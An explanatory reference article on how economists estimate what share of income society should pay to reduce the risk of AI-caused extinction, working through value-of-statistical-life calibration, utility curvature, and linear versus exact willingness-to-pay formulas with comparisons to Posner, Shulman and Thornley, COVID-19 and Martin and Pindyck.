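# How Much of Its Income Should Society Pay to Reduce the Risk of Extinction from AI? Estimates from Models that Put a Value on Being Alive

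## The question and the quantities it needs

Economists have long had methods for deciding how much money a small reduction in the risk of death is worth. Some now apply these methods to the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction. They ask, for example, what share of income it would be worth giving up to remove a 1% chance that AI kills everyone.

When US government agencies assess the cost of safety rules, they value each death prevented at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth roughly $100,000, which is more than the average American's income for a year, since US GDP per person is about $85,000. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, started from this calculation and built a model around it in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). In most of the scenarios he tried, he found a case for spending at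 least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk, even if the welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

Economists took up the subject before the public did. In *i think we will be ok*, the economist Gans described Jones's paper as central to the discussion of extinction at a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. In May 2026 Andrew Leigh, an economist in the Australian government, gave a public lecture in Tasmania called *The economics of human extinction*, published by the Australian Treasury. He titled its first part "The last externality". An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it.

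The debate became widespread in September 2026. On 8 September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives". Researchers had left AI companies with such warnings before, but this time key staff who were still at the company publicly endorsed the view, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. One of them, Evan Hubinger, thought current risks were low but gave a 10% chance that AI kills all humans within ten years if proper safeguards are missing, according to Maxwell (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. Leaders of OpenAI had made alarming remarks only days earlier, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. By 25 September Duncan Weldon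 could write in the Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) that AI risk "seems to have gone mainstream". Weldon also mentioned the cynical reading that companies about to sell shares have a motive to advertise how powerful their product is.

The economist Justin Wolfers then brought the question to a general audience. On 23 September he published a post called *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*, and five days later Wolfers (2026) answered questions about it in *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*. He argued that Americans should get more comfortable with the prospect of losing the money they have bet on AI, because that money amounts to a year or two of GDP growth while the real costs and benefits run to "quadrillions or quintillions of dollars". Wolfers did not show a calculation for these figures. One done for this reference, which values eight billion lives at $10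 million each, gives $80 quadrillion. Reaching quintillions requires counting something more, such as people not yet born or the gains from much faster growth.

Jones has been on leave from Stanford since 30 June 2026 as a paid employee of Anthropic, one of the companies in the debate. He disclosed this in *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), the Chinese translation of an article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. The study of AI risk spending is from March 2025, more than a year before his leave began.

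### Willingness to pay, optimal spending and acceptable risk

The $100,000 above is an estimate of willingness to pay (WTP), the most people could pay for a given reduction in risk without being worse off. WTP depends on the size of the reduction, so people would pay more to bring a 1% risk down to zero than to bring it down to 0.5%. It doesn't depend on how anyone would achieve the reduction, so it makes sense to ask what people would pay to stop an asteroid even if no existing rocket could deflect it.

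Optimal spending is the budget at which the last dollar spent on reducing risk buys a reduction worth exactly one dollar. It depends on what money can achieve, and it can be far below WTP. Suppose, using figures invented for this report, that the first $1,000 per person lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the next $1,000 by 0.02 points, and another $1,000 by 0.005 points. At $10 million a life, these steps are worth $10,000, $2,000 and $500 to each person. The best budget is therefore $2,000, because the third step costs more than it is worth. Yet the WTP for the same total reduction of 0.12 points is $12,000, six times the budget. If safety research achieved nothing, the best budget would be zero, but the WTP for removing the whole risk would still be $100,000.

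Jones distinguishes between the two. In July 2025 slides with the same title as the paper, he follows the $100,000 with a note that the answer is incomplete without knowing how effective mitigation is. He told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he could not name the right amount to spend, only that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That is a claim about optimal spending, so it depends on both the value of life and a belief that the money would do some good.

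A related question is how much risk of extinction to accept in return for growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagined an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but might end humanity, and asked how long people should keep using it. His answers are probabilities of extinction rather than budgets, and they range from a few percent to one in three depending on the utility function. In the 2025 study, Jones calls the spending question "complementary" to this one. There he assumes that AI will come and asks what to do about the danger. The estimates that follow also assume that AI will come.

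### Utility when one of the outcomes is death

Comparing a loss of income with a chance of death requires a scale that measures both. Flow utility, written u(c), is wellbeing in one year of life at consumption c, on a scale where death is zero. A year with a score of 4 is then better than being dead, and two such years are worth as much as one year with a score of 8. A 1% chance of dying now reduces expected utility over the rest of a person's life by 1%.

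The zero is a convention, and economists could have given death any other number. Once they choose zero, though, a life that people prefer to death must have a positive score, and the usual utility functions do not deliver that by themselves. The models therefore use this form:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ)/(1−θ)

The curvature, θ, sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. The intercept, ū, sets how good being alive is compared with being dead. With θ = 2, the value Jones uses, the formula simplifies to u(c) = ū − 1/c.

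Curvature, the more familiar of the two, means that extra consumption adds less utility the more a person already consumes. If consumption is measured so that the average American has c = 1, a person who goes from half the average to the average gains one unit of utility, since −1/c rises from −2 to −1. Going from the average to twice the average takes twice as much extra money but adds only half a unit. At any moment, an additional dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone with twice the consumption. Jones makes the same point in his slides by saying that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television.

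Without the intercept, ū, average consumption gives a utility of −1, which is worse than death, and doubling everyone's consumption raises it only to −0.5. A government that maximised this function would prefer extinction. Economists can usually ignore ū because it appears on both sides of a choice between two salaries and cancels. In a choice between a salary and death, it appears only on the salary side, so it is one of the most important numbers in the model for this question.

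Jones points out that when θ is above 1, the intercept ū is also the upper limit on what a year of life can be worth. The consumption term is then negative and shrinks toward zero as people get richer, so flow utility can approach ū but never pass it, however rich AI makes people.

### The baseline calibration

Economists can't observe ū, so they infer it from what people pay to avoid small risks. They usually summarize this evidence as the value of a statistical life (VSL), the total a group pays for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to eliminate a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they pay $10 million in total and prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million. Despite its name, the VSL isn't a price at which anyone would agree to die, and it comes from behaviour toward risks far smaller than 1%.

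The link from the VSL to the utility function takes a few steps. Suppose a person has 40 years left, all at the same consumption c, and faces a small chance ε of dying now. The expected loss is ε × 40 × u(c). Paying a small sum p this year costs p × u′(c), where u′(c) is marginal utility, the gain from one more unit of consumption. The most the person will pay makes the two sides equal:

p/ε = 40 × u(c)/u′(c)

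The ratio p/ε is the payment per unit of risk, which is the VSL. Divide both sides by c, and the left side becomes the life-to-consumption ratio, R, which is the VSL in units of one year's consumption per person. The right side becomes 40 × v, where

v = u(c)/(u′(c)c)

is the annual value of life: the value of one year of life in units of a year's consumption.

Jones divides $10 million by US consumption per person in 2023, which was $56,000, and gets an R of about 180. He has in mind an American aged about 40 with about 40 years left to live. His 2025 study uses R directly, without splitting it up by year. The values of v and ū below were calculated for this reference, using the method of *The A.I. Dilemma*. Spreading 180 evenly over 40 years gives v = 180/40 = 4.5. With θ = 2, marginal utility is 1/c², so v = (ū − 1/c) × c²/c = ūc − 1. At c = 1, v = ū − 1, so ū must be 5.5.

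| Quantity | Symbol | Baseline value | Source of the number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of a statistical life | VSL | $10 million | US policy |
| Consumption per person in a year | c | $56,000, set to 1 | US average, 2023 |
| Life-to-consumption ratio | R | about 180 | $10 million ÷ $56,000 |
| Remaining years of life | – | 40 | an American aged about 40 |
| Annual value of life | v | about 4.5 | 180 ÷ 40 |
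| Curvature | θ | 2 | Jones's choice |
| Intercept | ū | 5.5 | v + 1, when θ = 2 and c = 1 |

A year of life is thus worth four and a half years of consumption, or about $250,000. A year can be worth more than everything a person consumes in it because v is calculated by valuing every dollar of consumption at what the last dollar is worth. For an average American, the last dollar buys something fairly dispensable, while the first few thousand buy food and shelter. Jones likens the difference to consumer surplus, the gap between what a purchase is worth to people and what they pay for it.

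*The A.I. Dilemma* uses different figures, v = 6 and ū = 7, and writes γ instead of θ. The dollar value of a year of life is the same, $250,000, but Jones divided it by consumption of $40,000 instead of $56,000, which explains the different figures.

At the baseline, an average year has a utility of 4.5. Doubling consumption raises it to 5, and unlimited consumption would raise it to 5.5, a gain of 22%. Utility falls to zero when consumption is 1/5.5 of the average, or about $10,000 a year, and below that level the formula implies that life is worse than death. Many people live on less than that and don't see their lives that way, which suggests that the formula fits people near the American average better than it fits the poor.

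The word "income" can be misleading here. The person in these models consumes everything they earn except what they spend on safety, so a share of consumption is the same as a share of GDP. In the United States, the two differ because GDP also includes investment and government purchases. The $100,000 for removing a 1% risk equals 1.8 years of consumption at $56,000 per person, but about 1.2 years of GDP at $85,000 per person.

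### Simplifications in the baseline

The calibration gives all 40 remaining years equal weight, but Jones discounts the future by about 1% a year. In a calculation made for this reference, each year is worth 0.99 of the year before, so 40 years count as (1 − 0.99^40)/0.01, or about 33. Dividing the fixed $10 million VSL by 33 instead of 40 raises v from 4.5 to about 5.4. That change is modest compared with the uncertainty in the VSL itself, for which Jones tries values from $5 million to $15 million.

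Using one representative person for everybody hides more, because the value of a year of life rises steeply with consumption. With ū = 5.5 and θ = 2, the formula v = ūc − 1 gives 1.75 for a person with half the average consumption and 10 for a person with twice the average. In dollars, a year of life is worth about $49,000 for the poorer person and $1.1 million for the richer one (also calculated for this report). Few people would want a government to value lives that way, and US agencies avoid the issue by using one figure for everyone. But the direction of the effect is realistic. Jones observes that people for whom an extra dollar still matters a great deal have more reason to gamble on growth, and rich people have more reason to pay for safety. We also can't infer much from an American average about what people in much poorer countries would give up.

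Finally, the baseline counts only each person's own death as the harm of extinction. Suppose a disease is certain to kill a randomly chosen 1% of people, while an AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Each person faces the same 1% risk of death in both cases, so their WTP to remove it is also the same. Many people would consider the AI far worse, because 99% of humanity would survive the disease and could mourn, recover and have children. The baseline gives no weight to people not yet born or to parents' wish that their children outlive them. Jones calls this version "selfish" and uses it deliberately, because if selfish people would pay a great deal, the case for paying does not depend on views about what we owe the future.

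## The simple estimate: risk times the value of a life times the population

The quickest way to estimate WTP is to multiply the reduction in the risk of death by the VSL and by the number of people whose risk falls. This product, the linear figure, does not account for the size of the payment, so doubling the risk reduction always doubles the estimate.

The estimate takes four choices, shown here for the United States in round numbers:

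1. The risk reduction. Suppose a policy would remove a 1% chance that AI kills everyone.
2. The VSL. At $10 million, removing that risk is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to each person.
3. The people counted. For about 340 million Americans, the total is $34 trillion.
4. The years over which they pay. Over 20 years, $34 trillion comes to $1.7 trillion a year, or about 5.5% of a GDP of $31 trillion.

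The total is 1.1 times a year's GDP. The size of the population doesn't affect that ratio, because the total and GDP both grow with the number of people. The ratio depends on the VSL relative to GDP per person. At these figures, GDP per person is about $91,000, slightly above the $85,000 in Jones's calculation.

The 20-year payment period is a somewhat questionable choice, because paying over 10 years would double the annual percentage even though people value safety the same. Dividing by 20 also ignores interest on the later payments and growth in GDP, which cancel out if their rates are equal. The 1% is a one-time reduction in risk that covers the whole period. If a 1% risk recurred every year, society would pay $34 trillion every year to remove it.

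### The values US agencies use now

Ten million dollars is now on the low side. The March 2026 version of the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department raises the number each year for inflation and real income growth. The US health department's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) gives almost the same figure for 2026, $14.1 million, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high estimate of $21.5 million. The table, calculated for this reference, repeats the example with these values.

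| VSL | Worth of removing a 1% risk, per person | Total for 340 million people | Share of GDP a year, over 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $6.6 million (health department, low) | $66,000 | $22 trillion | 3.6% |
| $10 million (baseline) | $100,000 | $34 trillion | 5.5% |
| $14.2 million (transportation department) | $142,000 | $48 trillion | 7.8% |
| $21.5 million (health department, high) | $215,000 | $73 trillion | 11.8% |

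The evidence behind such numbers is rougher than the agreement between the two departments suggests. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2024) recommends $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, with a standard deviation of $7.2 million. It averages 26 estimates that run from $1.3 million to $30 million, all from studies published between 1974 and 1991. Five of the estimates come from surveys that ask people what they would pay. The other 21 come from wages. Economists compare the pay in dangerous and safer jobs to infer how much extra money workers require to accept more risk. The agency warns that the wage estimates may contain considerable measurement error and that people's preferences may have changed since.

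The use of the VSL has also become political. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the lives saved by cutting fine particles and ozone, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026). The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* (2026) objected that agencies had relied for decades, under different administrations, on a broad consensus about how to value such risks. In February the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its 2024 VSL guidance, partly because it thought the guidance appeared to inflate benefits, and returned to a method in line with those of other agencies. None of this is new evidence about what people pay for safety, so it gives no reason to change the estimate.

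### Counting the whole world

Counting only Americans leaves out most of the people who would die if AI killed everyone. Including the rest of the world requires a VSL for people with much lower incomes, for whom there is little evidence. Most of the research comes from rich countries, according to *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*.

This reference's own calculation assumes eight billion people and a world GDP of $120 trillion a year, or $15,000 per person. If the American value of $10 million per life applies to everyone, removing a 1% risk is worth $800 trillion, or nearly seven years of world GDP. Paying that over 20 years would take a third of world GDP each year. The average person would owe $100,000 on an income of $15,000 a year, so this is clearly wrong as an estimate of what people could pay.

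The simplest correction lowers the VSL in proportion to income. Kearsley assumes that the VSL rises one for one with income as Americans grow richer over time. If the same rule holds between countries, the average person in the world has a VSL of about $1.65 million and would pay $16,500 to remove the risk. The world total falls to $132 trillion, about four times the total for the United States. That is 1.1 years of world GDP, or 5.5% a year over 20 years, the same share as for the United States.

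The rule may not hold, though. The income elasticity of the VSL is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. The EPA has used elasticities of 0.08, 0.4 and 1 to adjust for income growth, while its scientific advisers opposed adjusting for income differences between people living at the same time. With an elasticity of 0.4, a country with $15,000 per person has a VSL of about $4.9 million, and removing the risk is worth more than three years of its GDP. With an elasticity of 1.5, the VSL is about $670,000 and removing the risk is worth less than half a year's GDP (both calculated for this reference). The baseline utility function implies a high elasticity, like the second, so it supports spending a smaller percentage of income in poor countries than in rich ones.

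Any such scaling puts a higher dollar value on an American death than on a death elsewhere. *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card* shows that the United States would have the largest share of the pandemic's global cost even without this higher value, which makes its share larger still. The difference is acceptable in an estimate of what people would pay, but it does not mean that American lives matter more.

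### Earlier uses for catastrophic risk

Richard Posner, a federal judge who also wrote on economics, applied this kind of arithmetic to catastrophes in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. He covered asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism, but left out superintelligent machines because he thought they would require decades of scientific advances. In a talk that year, according to *Reason* magazine, he estimated the cost of a plague that would kill 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, with $700 trillion for the deaths, at $7 million each, and $300 trillion for pain and suffering.

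Posner valued each life at far less than $7 million when he estimated the cost of human extinction. The Harvard Crimson reported two reasons: people in poor countries have lower VSLs, and people value their lives less when the risk is remote. Because of the second, he divided the value of a life by 100 when the probability of death was below one in a million. *The Big One* (Parson 2007) explains how he then arrived at a cost of $600 trillion for extinction by a large asteroid. He counted six billion deaths, doubled that number to allow for future people who would never live, and valued each life at $50,000.

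The rule has the absurd consequence that killing a quarter of humanity costs five times as much as killing all of it. A smaller asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people is more likely, at about 1 in 250,000 a year, so Posner valued those lives at $2 million each, for a total of $3 quadrillion. Parson found none of Posner's arguments for the rule persuasive. For instance, people do ignore some tiny risks, but they overestimate others that are unfamiliar or dreaded.

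Posner also worked backwards, dividing what governments spend on a danger by the loss it would cause to find the probability at which the spending would equal the expected loss. Governments were then spending $4 million a year on asteroid detection. Dividing that by a loss of $3 quadrillion gives a chance of about 1 in 800 million. The estimated chance was about 3,000 times higher, so Posner concluded that governments should spend more. Parson accepted this conclusion but noted that the comparison leaves out what additional money can achieve.

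In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Matheny (2007) estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing an extinction-level asteroid impact. He argued that even a very unlikely extinction may be worth preventing, because the benefit includes the value of all future human lives. Counting those lives makes the population in the multiplication enormous, so almost any reduction in risk looks cheap.

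Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, object to using that approach for public budgets. Governments set their cost-effectiveness thresholds with present people in mind. If they applied those thresholds to benefits that include all future generations, they would have to adopt policies that most voters would reject, such as heavy taxes and cuts in medical care for tiny reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley therefore ask whether catastrophe prevention passes an ordinary cost-benefit test that gives no weight to future generations.

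They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. For the risk, they rely mainly on the philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates for the next 100 years are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. The world has fewer than nine billion people, so such a catastrophe would kill more than five in nine of them. An average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, which is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

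They then propose a set of measures for the US government. It includes vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. The items add up to $320 billion over a decade, and Shulman and Thornley assume a cost of $400 billion to be safe. They expect the measures to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

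- A reduction of 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, since not everyone dies in a global catastrophe.
- Among 330 million people, that prevents 181,500 deaths on average.
- At $7 million each, the bottom of the transportation department's range at the time, the deaths prevented are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

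About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. That alone exceeds the $400 billion cost, so the argument works without giving any weight to future generations or foreigners. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is a better guess. With that reduction, a VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

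The weak part of the estimate is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley argue that, across a thousand worlds like ours, the measures would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one. That is a low bar, but they rely on judgment rather than data to say the measures would clear it. Their other inputs are cautious, and they leave out smaller pandemics and the benefits to other countries.

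The result is also mostly about pandemics. AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's numbers but for at most $10 billion of the proposed budget. If lowering the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, $10 billion would pay for itself by lowering the risk by 0.0015 points, or about 1 in 65,000 (our calculation). Someone who thinks AI is dangerous and that research can help at all will find such a small reduction easy to believe. But this supports a budget of $10 billion over a decade, which is far less than 5% of GDP a year.

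### Where the method is valid

Extinction differs in kind from the workplace risks behind most VSL estimates. Workers choose their jobs and have some control over the dangers. The EPA says that how people perceive a risk depends partly on whether it is voluntary, whether they can control it, and whether it is ordinary or catastrophic. But it finds no consensus on how much these features change the value of safety, or even in which direction. Shulman and Thornley suspect that people would pay more to avoid dying in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic than in traffic. This is plausible, but it doesn't provide a number for the multiplication.

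The size of the risk is a more definite problem. A typical policy changes a person's risk of dying this year by about 1 in 10,000, according to *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* puts the upper end for its rules at 1 in 1,000 a year. Parson gives about the same limit from theory, because standard utility models yield a constant value of life only for risks below roughly 1 in 1,000.

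The VSL is the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in risk. Hammitt notes in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19* that in the standard model people pay less per unit of risk when the reduction is larger. Because of the curvature of utility, each further thousand dollars a person gives up hurts more than the one before. It therefore matters how large the payment is relative to what a person has to live on. The following table, calculated for this reference, uses a VSL of $10 million and consumption of $56,000 a year.

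| Risk removed | Linear figure per person | In years of consumption | Share of consumption if paid over 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | 0.02 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | 0.2 | 0.9% |
| 1% | $100,000 | 1.8 | 9% |
| 10% | $1 million | 18 | 89% |

The risk reduction in Shulman and Thornley's main case is close in size to those in the evidence. It is 0.055 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,800, spread over a decade, and the measures cost each American about $1,200 in total. A 1% risk of extinction is a hundred times the change in risk from a typical policy, and a 10% risk is a thousand times. Researchers faced the same difficulty when modelling Covid-19 policies. *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic* considers changes in the risk of death of up to about 1% in a year, and it adjusts the VSL downward for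 large changes instead of multiplying the risk by a fixed VSL.

Several small risks can together create the same problem. The linear estimate adds up the payments without limit, so ten separate catastrophes with a 1% risk each would justify paying $340 trillion, or eleven years of US GDP. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2015) shows that society should not necessarily avert every catastrophe it faces, even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost.

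Paying the linear figure for a 10% risk would leave a person with about $6,000 a year for two decades. That is below the $10,000 at which life is no better than death under the baseline utility function, so nobody with those preferences would agree to pay. At a risk of 22%, the linear figure reaches $2.2 million, which is everything an average American would consume in the 40 years they have left.

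## The exact estimate when the payment is large

Americans with the baseline preferences would refuse to pay the linear figure to remove a 10% risk, so their actual WTP must be lower. Finding it requires no new evidence, and the VSL still determines how much utility a person loses by dying. But the exact estimate calculates the utility lost by paying from the whole utility function, which gets steeper as consumption falls, rather than from the utility of the first dollar given up.

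### From indifference to a formula

Take an average American with 40 years left and consumption of 1 in each of them, where 1 stands for $56,000. There is a probability δ that AI kills everyone now. The person can remove this risk completely by giving up a share s of consumption in each of the next T years. Four steps give the largest s they would accept:

1. Remaining life is worth 40 × 4.5 = 180 units of utility. This is the same number as R, because at average consumption one more unit of consumption adds one unit of utility. A chance δ of losing it all therefore costs δR. For a 1% risk, that is 1.8 units.
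2. In a year of payment, consumption falls from 1 to 1 − s. With θ = 2, utility falls from ū − 1 to ū − 1/(1−s). The intercept cancels, and the loss is 1/(1−s) − 1, or s/(1−s).
3. Over T years the person loses T × s/(1−s).
4. At the largest acceptable payment, the loss from paying equals the loss from the risk, so T × s/(1−s) = δR.

Dividing by T gives the formula:

s/(1−s) = δR/T

The right side is the linear figure, expressed as a share of each year's consumption. The left side is what the person gives up divided by what they keep. If the linear figure is 18% of consumption, the exact share is 0.18/1.18, or 15.3%. When θ = 2, the exact share is lower than the linear figure by a percentage equal to the exact share. Thus 15.3% is 15.3% less than 18%, and an exact share of 50% is 50% less than a linear figure of 100%.

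For other values of θ, the steps are the same, but the loss in step 2 differs. The result is s = 1 − [1 + (θ−1)δR/T]^(−1/(θ−1)). When θ = 1, utility is ū plus the logarithm of consumption, and s = 1 − e^(−δR/T).

To check the exact estimate, suppose extinction is certain unless people pay for the rest of their lives, so δ = 1 and T = 40. The right side is then 4.5, and the exact share is 4.5/5.5, or 82%. That leaves about $10,000 a year, the level at which the baseline utility function makes life no better than death. This is the expected result, because a person facing certain death should be willing to give up all income above that level but no more.

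### What spreading the payment does

The table, calculated for this reference, applies the formula to a 1% risk with R = 180. R is the same in every column, so ū changes slightly with θ.

| Years of payment | Linear figure, share of consumption | Exact share, θ = 1 | Exact share, θ = 2 | Exact share, θ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 180% | 83% | 64% | 53% |
| 5 | 36% | 30% | 26% | 24% |
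| 10 | 18% | 16.5% | 15.3% | 14.3% |
| 20 | 9% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 7.9% |
| 40 | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.3% | 4.2% |

The risk is 1% in every row, but the linear figure is nearly three times too high in the first row and almost right in the last. The error depends on the size of each year's payment, and spreading the cost over more years removes most of it. This qualifies the earlier point that the VSL is reliable only for risks below about 1 in 1,000. Removing a 1-in-1,000 risk with a single year's payment has a linear figure of 18% and an exact share of 15.3%, and both are the same for removing a 1% risk with payments over ten years.

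The correction to the previous section's main example is therefore small. Removing a 1% risk over 20 years is worth 5.5% of US GDP a year by simple multiplication, and about 5.0% by the exact calculation with θ = 2. Inputs such as the 1% risk and the $10 million figure are more open to dispute than the linear method.

Spreading the payment over several years also makes the choice of θ, the curvature parameter, less important. Economists disagree about its value, and the estimates for θ = 1 and θ = 3 differ by 30 percentage points if the payment is made in one year, but by about two if it is spread over ten.

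When the risk is 10%, the linear figure is still too high for any payment period within an ordinary lifetime. Over 20 years, the exact share is 47% of consumption, which is about half the linear figure and leaves a person with more than $29,000 a year. Over 40 years, the exact share is 31% and the linear figure is 45%.

### Curvature and the budget limit

People would pay only 15.3%, rather than 18%, because each further dollar they give up would have bought something they need more than the last. They could afford 18%, and in most rows of the table the limit on what people can pay doesn't affect the result.

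The one-year case separates the two causes. A person for whom every dollar matters equally (θ = 0) would like to pay 180% of a year's consumption but has only 100%, so the budget limit removes 80 percentage points. A person with θ = 2 has the same budget but stops at 64%, with $20,000 left. By then an extra dollar is worth nearly eight times as much to them as before they paid anything, so they would rather accept the remaining risk than give up more.

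When θ is 1 or more, utility falls without bound as consumption approaches zero, so the exact share gets close to 100% for enormous risks but never reaches it. When θ is below 1, the share can reach the budget limit of 100%. At θ = 0.5, giving up all consumption for a year lowers utility by only 2 units. A person with this θ would pay 99% of a year's consumption to remove a 1% risk, and all of it to remove any risk above about 1.1%.

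An estimate that has reached the budget limit reflects how much people own far more than how large the danger is. With θ = 0, the one-year WTP is 100% of consumption for both a 2% risk and a 20% risk. With θ = 2, it is 78% for the 2% risk and 97% for the 20% risk. These last two numbers aren't very reliable, because people who lost 97% of their consumption would have about $1,500 to live on for a year, and construction workers' wages are poor evidence of the shape of the utility function at that level.

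### Borrowing

The number of years over which someone pays depends partly on whether they can borrow. Suppose the safety measure must be paid for this year. Without credit, the average American would pay at most 64% of a year's consumption, or $36,000. With an interest-free loan to repay over 40 years, the same person would give up 4.3% of consumption a year, for a total of about $96,000. That is close to the linear figure of $100,000. Nothing about the risk or the value of life has changed. (Real loans charge interest, but people also discount later payments, and the two roughly offset each other if the rates are similar.)

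Borrowing is harder for a whole society than for a household. When a household borrows, some other household consumes less and lends it the difference. If a government borrows from its own citizens to pay for safety research, the lenders consume less this year instead of the taxpayers, but the researchers and computers still have to come from this year's economy. A single country can borrow from abroad to import more than it exports, but the world as a whole can't.

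Society can, however, free up workers and materials by investing less, for example by building fewer houses and factories this year. People then don't have to cut consumption as much now, but they consume less later because they have less capital. This also has limits, because investment can't fall below zero and a builder can't become a competent safety researcher in a few months.

Society may also have a deadline, since measures against the danger are useless if they come too late. Jones considers periods of between 5 and 20 years before the risk is realised. If society has five years and can't shift the cost, the exact share for a 1% risk is 26% a year, compared with 8.3% if it has twenty. The total sacrifice is smaller over five years (1.3 years of consumption) than over twenty (1.65), because giving up the same amount in less time hurts more.

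### A published case: Covid-19

Jones had already used the exact method during the pandemic. In *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020) asked what share of one year's consumption Americans would give up to avoid the deaths that COVID-19 would cause. They considered two mortality rates for the whole population, 0.81% from an early study by Imperial College London and 0.44% from antibody tests in Indiana.

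With the lower mortality rate, 0.44% of people die, and each loses 14.5 years of life on average. A year of life is valued at six years of consumption. Multiplying these three numbers gives a linear estimate of 38% of a year's consumption. Allowing for curvature with θ = 2 reduces it to 0.384/1.384, or 28%. With the higher mortality rate, the linear estimate is 70.5% and the exact one is 41%.

A risk of less than half a percent produced a larger correction than a 1% risk of extinction did when the payments were spread over ten years, because Hall and colleagues put the whole cost into a single year. They left investment unchanged, and noted that cutting it to spread the loss would presumably give a figure between the linear and exact estimates.

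The exact method gave a lower figure than two other estimates from the time. Total US consumption was $14.7 trillion a year, and 41% of that is $6.1 trillion. Michael Greenstone and Vishan Nigam had estimated $7.9 trillion, even though they assumed a million fewer deaths. Hall and colleagues attribute more than the entire difference to diminishing marginal utility. Luigi Zingales had valued the lost lives at $65 trillion, which is more than four years of US consumption. Much of that figure comes from his assumption of 7.2 million deaths with 50 years lost for each, but he also made no allowance for diminishing marginal utility.

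Two details matter for comparisons with AI. First, Covid-19 mostly killed old people, while extinction would also kill everyone with 40 or 70 years left to live. By this report's calculation, if a disease with 0.44% mortality took 40 years of life from each victim instead of 14.5, the linear estimate would be 106% of a year's consumption and the exact estimate would be 51%. Second, the 28% is a share of consumption. Jones later cites it as 28% of GDP, but consumption equals GDP only in the model. The 28% is equivalent to about 18% of actual US GDP.

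### Why payments for several catastrophes do not add up

The pandemic study also contains an example of a more general problem. At the higher mortality rate, Americans would give up 23% of a year's consumption to avoid only the deaths of people under 65. The same numbers imply that they would give up 29% to avoid only the deaths of people aged 65 and over. These add up to 52%, but Americans would pay just 41% to avoid all the deaths, because someone who has already given up 23% of their consumption feels the next cut more.

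Martin and Pindyck worked this out for separate catastrophes in the 2015 paper where they warned against averting every catastrophe that passes a cost-benefit test by itself. Their simplest example has two periods, today and later, and two catastrophes that are certain to occur in the later period unless society averts them. Each halves consumption, so if both occur, consumption falls from 1 to 1/4. With θ = 2, no discounting and no intercept, utility is then −1 today and −4 later, for a total of −5.

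Averting one catastrophe raises later consumption to 1/2 and total utility to −3, before any payment. If society pays a share w of consumption in both periods, total utility is −3/(1−w). The WTP to avert one catastrophe is 40%, the value of w that returns total utility to −5, its level when neither is averted. If society averts both, total utility is −2/(1−w), which equals −5 when w is 60%. The WTP to avert both is therefore 60%, less than the 80% obtained by adding the WTPs for each one alone.

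Now suppose that averting each costs 35% of consumption. Society does best to avert exactly one, even though both projects look worthwhile because 35% is less than 40%. Utility is −4.62 if society averts one and −4.73 if it averts both. Averting both is still better than averting neither.

The same example also shows an opposite effect. Without the second catastrophe, society would pay only 33% to avert the first. The threat of a second catastrophe makes the future poorer, and poorer people gain more from whatever consumption they can protect. Martin and Pindyck call this background risk. So facing many dangers doesn't necessarily mean society should pay less to avert any one of them.

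In their full model, catastrophes arrive at random and can recur, and society pays a constant share w of its consumption forever. When θ = 2, the quantity w/(1−w), which also appears in the exact formula for extinction, adds up across catastrophes. The share w itself does not, because the benefits of removing several risks add up but each further payment hurts more than the last.

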